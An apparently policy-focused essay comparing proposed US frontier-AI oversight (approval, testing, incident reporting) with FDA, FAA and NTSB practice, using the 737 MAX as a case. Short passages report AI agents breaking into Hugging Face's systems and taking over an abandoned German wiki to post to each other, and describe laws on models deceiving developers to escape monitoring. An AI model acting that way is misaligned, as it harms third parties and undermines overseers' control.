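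**AI risks cross borders.** A drug mainly endangers the people who take it, and their own country's regulator can act, but a model released in one country can help someone attack computers in another. If the developer has published the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, nobody can recall the copies. Strict approval in the United States would therefore give limited protection against developers elsewhere, and might encourage some developers to move.

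Carpenter and Ezell consider the two most serious obstacles to be enforcing the rules and measuring catastrophic risks without the large samples and well-defined harms that drug regulators rely on.

### Designs that might still work

Carpenter and Ezell are still not convinced that approval is impossible for AI. They point out that the law partly created the conditions that approval relies on in medicine. "Investigational new drug" is a legal category, and a legislature could likewise define which models, and which changes to them, need a fresh review. Some borderline cases would be decided arbitrarily, as happens with many legal thresholds.

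Better tests would help reduce uncertainty. Carpenter and Ezell suggest giving *red teams*, who try to make a model misbehave, deeper access to the model, and also studying its internal workings. Carpenter argues in an earlier draft that a regulator may need to imagine possible disasters as carefully as it estimates their probabilities. This could lead regulators to overreact, because catastrophes are easy to imagine. The 2024 paper argues that an imagined catastrophe should not automatically trigger the strictest response, and that regulators should also consider how people would react to the danger.

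Several facts make enforcement and cross-border risks look more manageable. Training a frontier model takes enough computing power that data centre owners could notice an unreported attempt. The cost also limits the number of developers, and Carpenter suggests that they might monitor one another. European drug regulators long had weaker standards than the FDA, but they eventually moved towards the American standards instead of weakening them. These reasons for hope last only while frontier training stays expensive. If cheaper methods let hundreds of small groups build dangerous models, the regulator would lose track of them.

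Both papers favour starting with lighter rules and learning from them. A government could require developers to register models and report incidents, then add approval for the riskiest models once it had better tests. Approval could also work alongside legal liability. Carpenter argues that AI regulation may be easier to reverse than other kinds, so a limited trial would leave legislators free to expand or drop it.

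The FDA developed this way, but it did so over decades and gained many of its powers after disasters. Carpenter and Ezell admit that this is a weakness of gradual regulation when society might not recover from the worst accident. Their objections are strong reasons not to put every AI product through an FDA-style review. They are weaker against a narrow rule for the few most capable models, though even that rule would need tests good enough to justify refusing approval.

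### Two American plans from June 2026

Before May 2026, some administration officials compared their planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. President Trump's order of 2 June, which set up a voluntary scheme for early government access to models, is much weaker. The final version cut the review period to 30 days, from 90 in an unsigned draft, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

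Under the official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the 30 days end when a model is released to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get it before the public does. The wait before public release can therefore be longer than 30 days, as Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out. The order sets no consequence for a bad result.

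OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a federal law that would require testing of the most capable models before public release, once CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, has enough staff and expertise. CAISI would test both the model and its safeguards and could recommend changes, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings, explain its response and make the final decision. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked people or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

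| Question | FDA, for new drugs | June executive order | OpenAI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the overseers? | The president appoints the commissioner, with the Senate's consent, and can dismiss them | The president appoints the heads of the main agencies involved | Left open; CAISI's director would report to a senior cabinet member |
| Who pays them? | Congress, and companies through fees | Congress | Congress |
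| What may they see? | Trial data, factories and reports of side effects | Models that developers choose to share | Every model above a threshold, with its safeguards |
| What may they stop? | Human trials and sales | Nothing | Nothing |
| Who may overrule them? | The health secretary or a court | Developers can decline to take part | Developers decide whether to release |
| What if the review is late? | The drug stays off the market | The developer can go ahead | The developer can go ahead without penalty |

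In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology commentary that takes its title from the blueprint, Khan (2026) calls the compulsory evaluation closer to "advisory". A developer that ignored a warning would risk its reputation and, if the model later caused severe harm, a lawsuit. Khan thinks these pressures would be workable for most purposes but weakest for catastrophes, because damages paid afterwards can't undo one. The design avoids making a single government office the censor of new technology, which Khan accepts as a legitimate aim. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed letting the government block a release.

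Khan's other main worry is timing. The blueprint would have federal law replace state laws on frontier safety, but the federal system depends on measurements and qualified assessors that don't yet exist. If Congress cancelled the state laws first, there might be a period with neither state laws nor a working federal system. The blueprint does say that the federal framework should be in place before the states' rules are set aside, but that framework could become law before anyone is able to carry it out.

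### What happens when the reviewers are late

Suppose a company applies to sell a new heart drug on 1 March 2027. The FDA's initial check ends on 30 April, and its target for a decision falls at the end of February 2028. Two reviewers leave, a factory inspection slips, and the agency finishes three months late. The company can't sell the drug until the FDA approves it, even though the target date has passed. If it expected to earn $1 billion a year, the delay postpones about $250 million of sales, as well as patients' access to the drug. The company can complain to Congress, which reconsiders the fee programme every five years.

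Suppose Congress adopts OpenAI's blueprint with a 30-day deadline (the blueprint doesn't specify a number). CAISI has 20 specialists, and a full evaluation takes 60 weeks of one specialist's time, so the whole team needs three weeks for each model. Three developers submit models on the same day. If the team takes them one at a time, it finishes on days 21, 42 and 63, and the second and third developers can release their models on day 30 without a full evaluation. If the team splits its time equally among the three, it finishes them all on day 63, so all three developers can release their models on day 30 without a full evaluation.

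The first developer isn't bound by its result either. If the specialists find on day 21 that the safeguards don't stop the model from helping with a biological weapon, the developer can publish that finding with a reply and still release the model.

Khan suggests either replacing the automatic permission with a limited extension or giving CAISI enough money to keep up. In this example, an extra 30 days would cover the second evaluation, but the third would still be three days late. Doubling the staff would bring the third forward to about day 32, so both measures together would be enough. A draft House bill implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, but Khan expects the main difficulty to be hiring experts whom AI companies can pay far more.

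The blueprint's rule for late reviews resembles US drug law from 1938 to 1962, under which an application took effect unless the FDA acted in time. But Kelsey could refuse thalidomide, and could restart the clock when the company's evidence was incomplete. The blueprint gives CAISI no power to refuse, and doesn't say whether an incomplete submission would stop the clock.

### The executive order in practice

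The scheme soon looked less voluntary. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a wider release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law. The think tank, a frequent critic of Trump, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, subject to public disclosure and court review.

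What happened to GPT-5.6 could reasonably be called "licensing", but it was not approval regulation in Carpenter and Ezell's sense. A drug company pays for trials because it knows roughly what evidence the FDA will demand. An AI developer that can't find out what would satisfy the government has more reason to build relationships with officials than to run better tests.

Publishing the scheme would partly solve this problem. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the scheme was still secret on 13 October, which left outsiders unsure which models it covered. Testing under the order was still voluntary in December. Stan reports that the January dates companies have since accepted for control standards and board reviews are part of the separate White House accord.

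## What does aircraft certification show about letting companies check themselves?

In the United States, aircraft makers' own employees carry out most certification checks on the government's behalf. Flying has become extremely safe under this arrangement, but Boeing's 737 MAX also entered service under it with a flaw that contributed to the deaths of 346 people. Anyone who wants an FAA for AI, as Amodei does, therefore has to say how much of the checking AI companies would do themselves and who would oversee that work.

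### From a design to a flying aircraft

The FAA approves an airliner in stages, starting with a *type certificate* for the design. The maker and the agency agree on which rules apply and how the maker will show that the design meets them, and then analysis and testing begin. The wings, for example, must hold for three seconds under one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. Passengers must be able to leave a full cabin in 90 seconds with half the exits shut. Certifying a new type usually takes five to nine years.

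The FAA grants a *production certificate* after its inspectors check that the manufacturer's quality system will produce aircraft that match the approved design. Each finished aircraft then needs its own *airworthiness certificate*, which confirms that it matches the design and is safe to fly.

After delivery, the maker must still report certain dangerous failures within 24 hours of establishing that they happened. If the FAA finds an unsafe condition, it can issue an airworthiness directive, which requires owners to inspect or repair the aircraft before flying it again or by a set date.

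Aircraft makers often change an old design instead of starting a new one. The first 737 won its type certificate in 1967, and in 2017 the FAA approved the MAX as an amendment to it. An amended design generally has to meet the latest rules only in the parts that change and the parts those changes affect. This saves years, but it also gives a maker a reason to present a new aircraft as a modest variation on an old one. Boeing had another reason to do so, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each MAX if pilots of the older 737 needed simulator training to fly it.

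### How Boeing employees came to act for the FAA

American regulators have used private engineers since the 1940s, before the FAA existed. The people who know most about a new wing are usually the ones who designed it, and a government agency can't employ experts in every part of every aircraft. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

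The present programme, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), dates from a 2005 rule. The FAA authorises a company to act for it and approves a manual of procedures. The company then sets up a unit of employees to check its designs and aircraft against the rules. For each project, the company proposes certification plans, and the FAA decides which to review itself and which to leave to the unit. When a member of the unit signs that a part complies, the signature counts as the FAA's. The agency audits the unit and can take work back.

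Boeing employees who do certification work for the FAA draw a salary from the company while acting for the government. Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers at Boeing, who dealt with the agency directly. Under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), Boeing chose the members of its certification unit, and they reported to Boeing managers. The unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office overseeing it had about 45 staff. By late 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to the unit.

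### The software that pushed the nose down

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. When the nose rose steeply, the engines produced extra lift and the controls became lighter than the rules allow. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS automatically tilted the stabiliser (the small wing at the tail) to bring the nose down.

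The first version of MCAS worked only at high speed. It activated only when a steep angle and a strong g-force occurred together, and it could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees at most. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. The new version could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees at a time. It no longer needed the g-force reading, so one faulty angle sensor could activate it, and it could start again five seconds after the pilots had corrected it.

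How bad a failure would be determines whether a design may depend on one sensor. FAA standards set a maximum probability for each class of failure. The last column applies these limits to a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Failures this would allow in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
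| Major | Much more work for the crew, perhaps some injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 30 a year |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | One in about three years |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | One in about 330 years |

Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", assuming that pilots would recognise it and react within a few seconds. In 2012, however, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to react and had judged the outcome catastrophic. If Boeing had classed the activation as catastrophic, the design would have broken the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. The National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's later simulator tests reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the alarms that a broken sensor would set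 off at the same time.

### What the FAA didn't know

Boeing didn't tell the FAA about the ten-second result or send it certification documents explaining the 2016 change. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the stronger version anyway. But key certification engineers said they had not known, and neither had the officials who decided what training pilots would need.

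Boeing had asked those training officials to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. They agreed because they believed it worked only in rare conditions at high speed. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the officials. Prosecutors charged only the more senior of the two pilots, and a jury acquitted him.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX left Jakarta with an angle sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The pilots, who had never heard of MCAS, kept pulling the nose back up until they lost control, and all 189 people on board died.

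The FAA responded by ordering airlines to point pilots to an existing emergency procedure. That December its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Its pilots had cut the power to the stabiliser, as the procedure required, but at that speed they couldn't move it by hand. China grounded the MAX the next day. The FAA followed on 13 March, after most other countries.

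Delegation helps explain why MCAS entered service, but it does little to explain the second crash, because by then the FAA had its own estimate of the danger and full legal power to ground the fleet.

The House transportation committee's 2020 report blamed Boeing's assumptions and lack of openness, along with "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". It described two other disputes, over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection, in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own specialists. It also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the employees doing the FAA's work reported undue pressure.

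A panel of aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions, including the United States, found that extensive delegation doesn't in itself make flying less safe, provided the regulator stays closely enough involved. On the MAX, the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge whether Boeing was running the right checks. A regulator with so little information may not know when to use its powers, even if it has all the powers it needs.

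### Reform, and four missing bolts

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Makers must now tell the FAA about systems that, like MCAS, can act on an aircraft's controls without a command from the pilot. Before the FAA delegates work on a critical new feature, it must check the maker's assumptions about how pilots will react. The FAA must also approve each new member of the company unit that does delegated work, and managers who interfere with a member's work can be fined.

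An expert panel set up by the act reported in February 2024 that members of Boeing's reorganised unit could still face retaliation. The act had also set a deadline after which new airliners would need a modern cockpit alert system, but in 2022 Congress lifted the deadline for two unfinished versions of the MAX, on condition that Boeing made other safety improvements.

On 5 January 2024 a panel that filled an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 at about 15,000 feet. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts to open the panel during a repair, and nobody had put them back. The safety board blamed Boeing for inadequately training, guiding and supervising its workers, and criticised the FAA for not dealing effectively with repeated lapses in the factory's records.

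Unlike MCAS, which was a design failure, this was a production failure. The FAA had taken full control of MAX approvals in 2019, according to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026), so the agency, rather than a Boeing employee, had done the final check and issued this aircraft's airworthiness certificate. By the final inspection, the cabin wall hid the place where the bolts should have been, so an inspector from either Boeing or the FAA would probably not have noticed that they were missing.

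After the blowout the FAA limited Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month, a limit it had raised to 47 by July 2026. It has also relaxed its control of airworthiness certificates. From September 2025 Boeing and the agency took weekly turns at the final checks, and the FAA said the two sets of inspectors were reaching similar findings. In July 2026 it let Boeing resume issuing the certificates for all its new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the decision followed an eight-month review.

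Alternating between Boeing's inspectors and the FAA's was a sensible experiment, and other regulators could copy it before they delegate. It could show whether Boeing's staff were more lenient than the government's, but not whether both were missing the same hidden faults. Someone could have seen the missing bolts earlier in manufacturing, and the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said the agency's inspectors would now have more time to look for defects at that stage.

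In 2026, Boeing regained the authority to perform the last check on each aircraft. It had kept its wider delegation, which includes design work, throughout the crisis, and the FAA renewed that delegation for three years in 2025.

### The safety record under delegation

The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, counted 95 accidents involving scheduled commercial flights in 2024, or 2.56 per million departures. Ten of them were fatal, about one in every 3.7 million departures, and 296 people died.

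Flying has become far safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated that between 1968 and 1977 one passenger died for every 350,000 who boarded a flight. From 2018 to 2022 the rate was one in 13.7 million, even including both MAX crashes. In the United States, no airline accident killed more than one passenger between February 2009 and January 2025, when an army helicopter collided with a regional jet near Washington.

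Manufacturers' employees were checking aircraft for the government throughout these decades, so delegation is compatible with a very high level of safety. It is harder to tell whether delegation contributed to that safety, because engines, navigation and pilot training all improved over the same period, and independent investigators worked out the causes of crashes. There is also no obvious country to compare with, since European regulators rely heavily on approved design organisations within manufacturers too.

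The MAX had made roughly 500,000 flights and had two fatal crashes before regulators grounded it. That is about four fatal crashes per million flights, some fifteen times the worldwide rate in 2024. Delegation had worked well enough on many designs, but it failed on the MAX, whose maker had changed a critical system late and had a commercial reason to downplay the change.

AI companies could make a similar case for delegation, since their own staff know their models best. But they don't yet have fifty years of falling death rates to support it, and Boeing's unit checked against detailed rules that earlier crashes had helped shape.

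### Amodei's proposals of June 2026

Amodei's June essay compares frontier models to aeroplanes and argues that the government should be able to block or reverse a dangerous release. The accompanying framework (Anthropic, 2026) sets out who would have to do what.

The framework would apply to a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and do useful work 40% of the time, together perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. They would reach the computing threshold in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

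Because a developer has to meet both tests to be covered, a start-up that earned $200 million and spent $600 million on research would be exempt, however large its model. Aviation has no such exemption. The FAA has lighter rules for small aircraft, but a small company that builds an airliner must meet the same design standards as Boeing.

The tests would cover four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up any of the other three. Developers would test their own models, publish summaries of the results and assess their overall risks at least every six months. They would also have to bring in an outside evaluator regularly, starting within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would read the developer's unredacted reports, examine its most capable models, question the company and publish a review.

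The framework is more cautious than the essay about blocking a release. It says there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter dangerous models, then lists options for lawmakers. An agency might fine a developer, forbid further releases until the developer corrects a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. But one suggested safeguard would require the agency to go to court to do any of this. Another would stop it from acting on its own assessment of the risk. It could step in only if reports were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified, biased or short of time or access, or if the developer or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe.

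Suppose lawmakers chose that last safeguard, and a developer and a well-qualified evaluator both concluded that a new model can't help anyone make a pathogen. If the agency's own biologists found that it can, the agency still could not hold the model back, because all the paperwork would be in order. FAA engineers, by contrast, can refuse to certify a wing they think is too weak, whatever the maker's employees have signed.

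| Question | FAA | Boeing's delegated unit | Anthropic's June framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the overseers? | The president appoints the administrator for five years, with the Senate's consent, and can dismiss them | Boeing, though the FAA must approve new members | The developer would engage its evaluator; an agency might license evaluators or assign them |
| Who pays them? | Congress, largely from taxes on flying | Boeing | Left open; government or pooled industry money is one option |
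| What may they see? | Designs, tests, factories and aircraft | Boeing's designs, test results and aircraft | Unredacted reports and the most capable models |
| What may they stop? | Approval of a design, production, a delivery or a whole fleet | Any approval the FAA has left to them | Evaluators, nothing; the agency might block releases or restrict use |
| Who may overrule them? | The courts, and Congress by changing the law | The FAA | The courts |

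### The November additions

Amodei went further five months later. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation built on five principles, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out:

1. A developer would assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or started using one internally.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test frontier models, and the government could block training and internal use as well as public release.
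3. Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much more capable model could help to build the next one.
5. The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The second principle brings the plan closer to the FAA's system, because it would require testers to hold a government licence. It also covers dangers that arise inside the company before any release. The fourth and fifth principles have no real equivalent in aviation, since the FAA can refuse to approve a design but doesn't tell Boeing how long to wait before using one aircraft to develop another.

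Amodei doesn't want a certificate to protect companies from lawsuits. He argues that complying with the law should not remove a company's liability for harm, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this passage and agrees with it in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. But Mowshowitz, a writer who thinks AI companies are taking far too much risk, considers even Anthropic's best safety practices "woefully inadequate", so a regulator that made every company match them would not satisfy him.

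### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an investor and adviser to President Trump, makes the opposite complaint. In August, according to Kahn's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (2026), he accused Amodei of using fear of AI to seek regulatory capture through strict rules that Anthropic's smaller rivals couldn't afford. Sacks compared the proposed regulator to the DMV, the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted long waits for approval that would help China. He repeated the charge against the November plan, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

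Amodei replied in August that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones. The June framework supports this claim, since most start-ups would fall below its revenue and spending thresholds. A start-up that grew past them would face new costs just as it became a serious competitor, though a company with $500 million in revenue can probably afford an evaluator. Kahn notes that regulation doesn't have to destroy competition, since San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. There is less competition in large airliners, most of which are made by Boeing and Airbus, but the huge cost of developing one would keep most rivals out even without certification.

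The MAX points to a kind of capture that Sacks's argument leaves out. Boeing could influence its regulator without rules that shut out competitors, because it dealt with the same FAA office year after year, knew more than the officials did, and could sometimes persuade their managers to overrule them. Exempting start-ups would not prevent this, and might make it worse, because the regulator would deal only with the few largest developers.

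### What the proposals copy from the FAA, and what they lack

The proposals copy the FAA's power to withdraw a product already in use, and they would make companies report serious incidents, though within 15 days rather than the FAA's 24 hours. They also copy the FAA's practice of delegating checks to companies more closely than the phrase "an FAA for AI" suggests. Under the June framework, the developer does the main testing and writes the risk report, and the outside evaluator starts from that report. FAA staff likewise started from Boeing's description of MCAS. But the evaluator could try the model directly, which might uncover something the developer left out.

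The June framework lacks the central rule of certification, that an aircraft may not carry passengers until someone with legal authority has approved it. Under it, a developer could release a model without a certificate, and the agency would have to find a reason to intervene. Compulsory testing under the November plan could add this rule if the law required models to pass before release, as the essay's comparison with aeroplanes implies.

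Neither plan has anything like the FAA's detailed design standards. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that the government's June order against Anthropic's models followed the discovery that people could bypass the safeguards on Fable 5. No published rule specified how well those safeguards had to resist attack, so nobody could say whether the model had failed. The well-defined administrative process Amodei calls for would make such decisions less arbitrary, but officials would still need a standard to apply.

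The FAA's production certificates would add little in AI, because a computer can copy a model exactly, whereas a factory can leave the bolts out of a single aircraft. Changes to an approved design matter much more. Anthropic's framework calls for a new public report when a developer releases a model that is "materially more capable" than its earlier ones or has materially weaker safeguards, and the developer would normally be the first to judge whether a change is material. Boeing made the same kind of judgement in 2016, when it raised the limit on MCAS from 0.6 degrees to 2.5.

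## Who finds out what went wrong after an accident?

After a plane crash in the United States, investigators from an agency that had no part in approving the aircraft can demand the manufacturer's records. No such agency exists for AI. When OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, OpenAI invited outside researchers to study the incident, and they agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had handled it.

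### The National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents and the more serious accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It started in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also houses the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Congress made it a separate agency in 1974 because its investigators may have to find the FAA partly at fault, as they did over the missing bolts on the 737 MAX 9.

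NTSB investigators can enter a crash site, remove wreckage for testing, copy records and subpoena documents and witnesses. But the NTSB can't ground an aircraft, fine an airline or write a rule. It publishes its finding of the probable cause and recommends changes. The Transportation Department must respond within 90 days to recommendations addressed to it and give reasons for any refusal. Having no rules of its own probably helps the board, since it never has to judge a design it approved.

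Federal law also keeps the board's reports, including its findings of cause, out of lawsuits for damages. Victims' lawyers can use much of the factual evidence that investigators collect, but they have to prove the cause of the crash themselves. A manufacturer therefore risks less by helping the board find the cause.

The NTSB has only about 400 staff, so it borrows expertise from the organisations involved. It can name the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union as *parties* to an investigation, and the FAA takes part by right. Their engineers help gather evidence under an NTSB investigator's direction. Lawyers and insurers can't take part. The parties may propose findings, but the board's staff write the analysis and its members vote on the cause.

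In 1999, RAND Corporation researchers whom the board had asked to study its methods raised the concern that a manufacturer facing huge lawsuits might steer the evidence. The board can punish a party that misbehaves. In 2024, after a Boeing executive discussed the unfinished investigation into the bolts with reporters, the board cut off the company's access to the evidence and said it would subpoena Boeing to appear at a hearing.

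The NTSB has made over 15,000 recommendations and, by its own count, recipients have adopted more than 80% of them. That is impressive for a body that can't compel anyone to follow its advice, though the board itself judges which responses are good enough. Adoption can also take decades. After a train collision in Connecticut in 1969, the board called for systems that stop a train automatically when the driver misses a signal. Congress required them in 2008, and railways finished installing them at the end of 2020. In the meantime, the board investigated more than 150 accidents that such systems could have prevented, in which more than 300 people died.

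### Learning from near misses

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance to approach the airport. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The FAA set up a scheme for reporting such near misses in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA to take over. NASA has aviation expertise but no power over pilots. It has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976, mostly with FAA funding.

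Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send in reports with their names on a detachable strip. NASA may call them for more details, then returns the strip as proof of the report and deletes anything that could identify them. The FAA can't use the report to punish the sender. If it learns of the mistake in another way, it can still record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension under these conditions:

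- The mistake was not deliberate.
- It involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the person was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the past five years.
- The person sent the report within ten days.

Reports about crimes and accidents get no such protection, and NASA passes them on to the authorities with the names attached.

NASA has received more than two million reports, recently about 100,000 a year. They are useful for discovering hazards but not for measuring how common those hazards are, because people choose whether to report, so a count of reports shows only the minimum number of events. Suppose pilots stray from their assigned altitude 10,000 times in a year and report 10% of the cases, producing 1,000 reports. The next year, better training cuts the mistakes to 6,000, but a publicity campaign raises the reporting rate to 20%,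 producing 1,200 reports. Reports have risen by 20% even though mistakes have fallen by 40%.

Warnings are also useless if nobody acts on them. After a helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB reviewed records that the FAA already had. They showed that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other near the airport 15,214 times in just over three years.

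### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board, the closest digital equivalent of the NTSB, lasted less than three years. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and it started work in February 2022 with 15 part-time members, about half of them from government.

The best-known investigation by the US Cyber Safety Review Board concerned Microsoft. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The board reported in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. It also got Microsoft to correct its published theory of how the hackers obtained the key. Microsoft had told the board that the theory was wrong, but changed its public statement only in March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly.

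Microsoft cooperated, but a company that refused would have faced no penalty, because the board had no subpoena power. The Biden administration asked Congress for that power in 2023 and didn't get it. The board was also not fully independent in choosing its cases, since its chair was a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security. The president had ordered it to start with the SolarWinds hack, a Russian operation against federal agencies, but it never reviewed that hack.

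In January 2025, as the Trump administration took office, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees. One of these, the Cyber Safety Review Board, was investigating how Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies. Congress had not created the board by statute, so the administration could end it without congressional approval. By July 2026, the government had not revived it.

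| Question | NTSB | ASRS | Cyber Safety Review Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the overseers? | The president appoints five members, with the Senate's consent, and dismissed one early in 2025 | NASA chooses who runs it | The Department of Homeland Security |
| Who pays them? | Congress | Mostly the FAA | The department, though outside members were unpaid |
| What may they see? | Wreckage, records and witnesses, by subpoena if necessary | Whatever people choose to report | Whatever companies and agencies agreed to share |
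| What may they stop? | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Who may overrule them? | Nobody can rewrite its findings, but recipients can reject its recommendations | The FAA could end the arrangement | The department could dismiss the members |

### What AI companies must report

Several laws now require AI developers to report serious incidents, but a duty to report does not ensure that anyone investigates. California gives developers 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules, lists incident reporting as a feature many of them share.

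Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident identically. Three of the four categories require actual physical injury or catastrophic damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer may need to investigate to find out whether these conditions hold, even though the purpose of a report is to prompt an investigation.

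Even a report that meets the definition may contain little more than a date and a brief summary. California's reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the law's text on CounselStack exempts them from public records requests. Confidentiality makes honest reporting easier, as it does at NASA, but NASA publishes its reports after removing the names.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that six House members introduced in July 2026, defines reportable incidents more broadly. Developers would have 72 hours to report unauthorised access to a model's weights, deception by a model outside a test designed to elicit it, or loss of control over a model, whether or not anyone was hurt. The reports would go to a new official in the Commerce Department. The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, but its reporting provisions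 include no power to subpoena witnesses or demand documents, so the government might be unable to get the evidence it needs to decide whether a suspension is justified. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new session begins in January 2027.

The European Union has stronger powers on paper. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the European Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Office has also been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that the unit that would do this for frontier models has 36 people.

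The AI Incident Database, which volunteers have maintained since 2020, has the widest scope. It lists roughly 1,600 incidents, mostly from news reports, and its editors can't require anyone to answer their questions.

| Rule or database | Deadline | Does it cover an escape that injures nobody? | May anyone investigate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Only if it meets the conditions on deception | The attorney general, for suspected breaches of the law |
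| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | As in California | As in California |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | 72 hours | Yes, as a loss of control | The reporting provisions give nobody the power |
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay; a code of practice sets five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm | Unclear | The AI Office |
| AI Incident Database | None | Yes, if it becomes public | No |

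All these systems fail if the developer doesn't notice an incident or doesn't report it. In 2026 OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own) took over an abandoned German wiki for two months and left each other about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that the company's leaders knew weeks before they confirmed it in September. The Commission then said OpenAI had filed a report, but did not say when.

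### Who disclosed what about the Hugging Face incident

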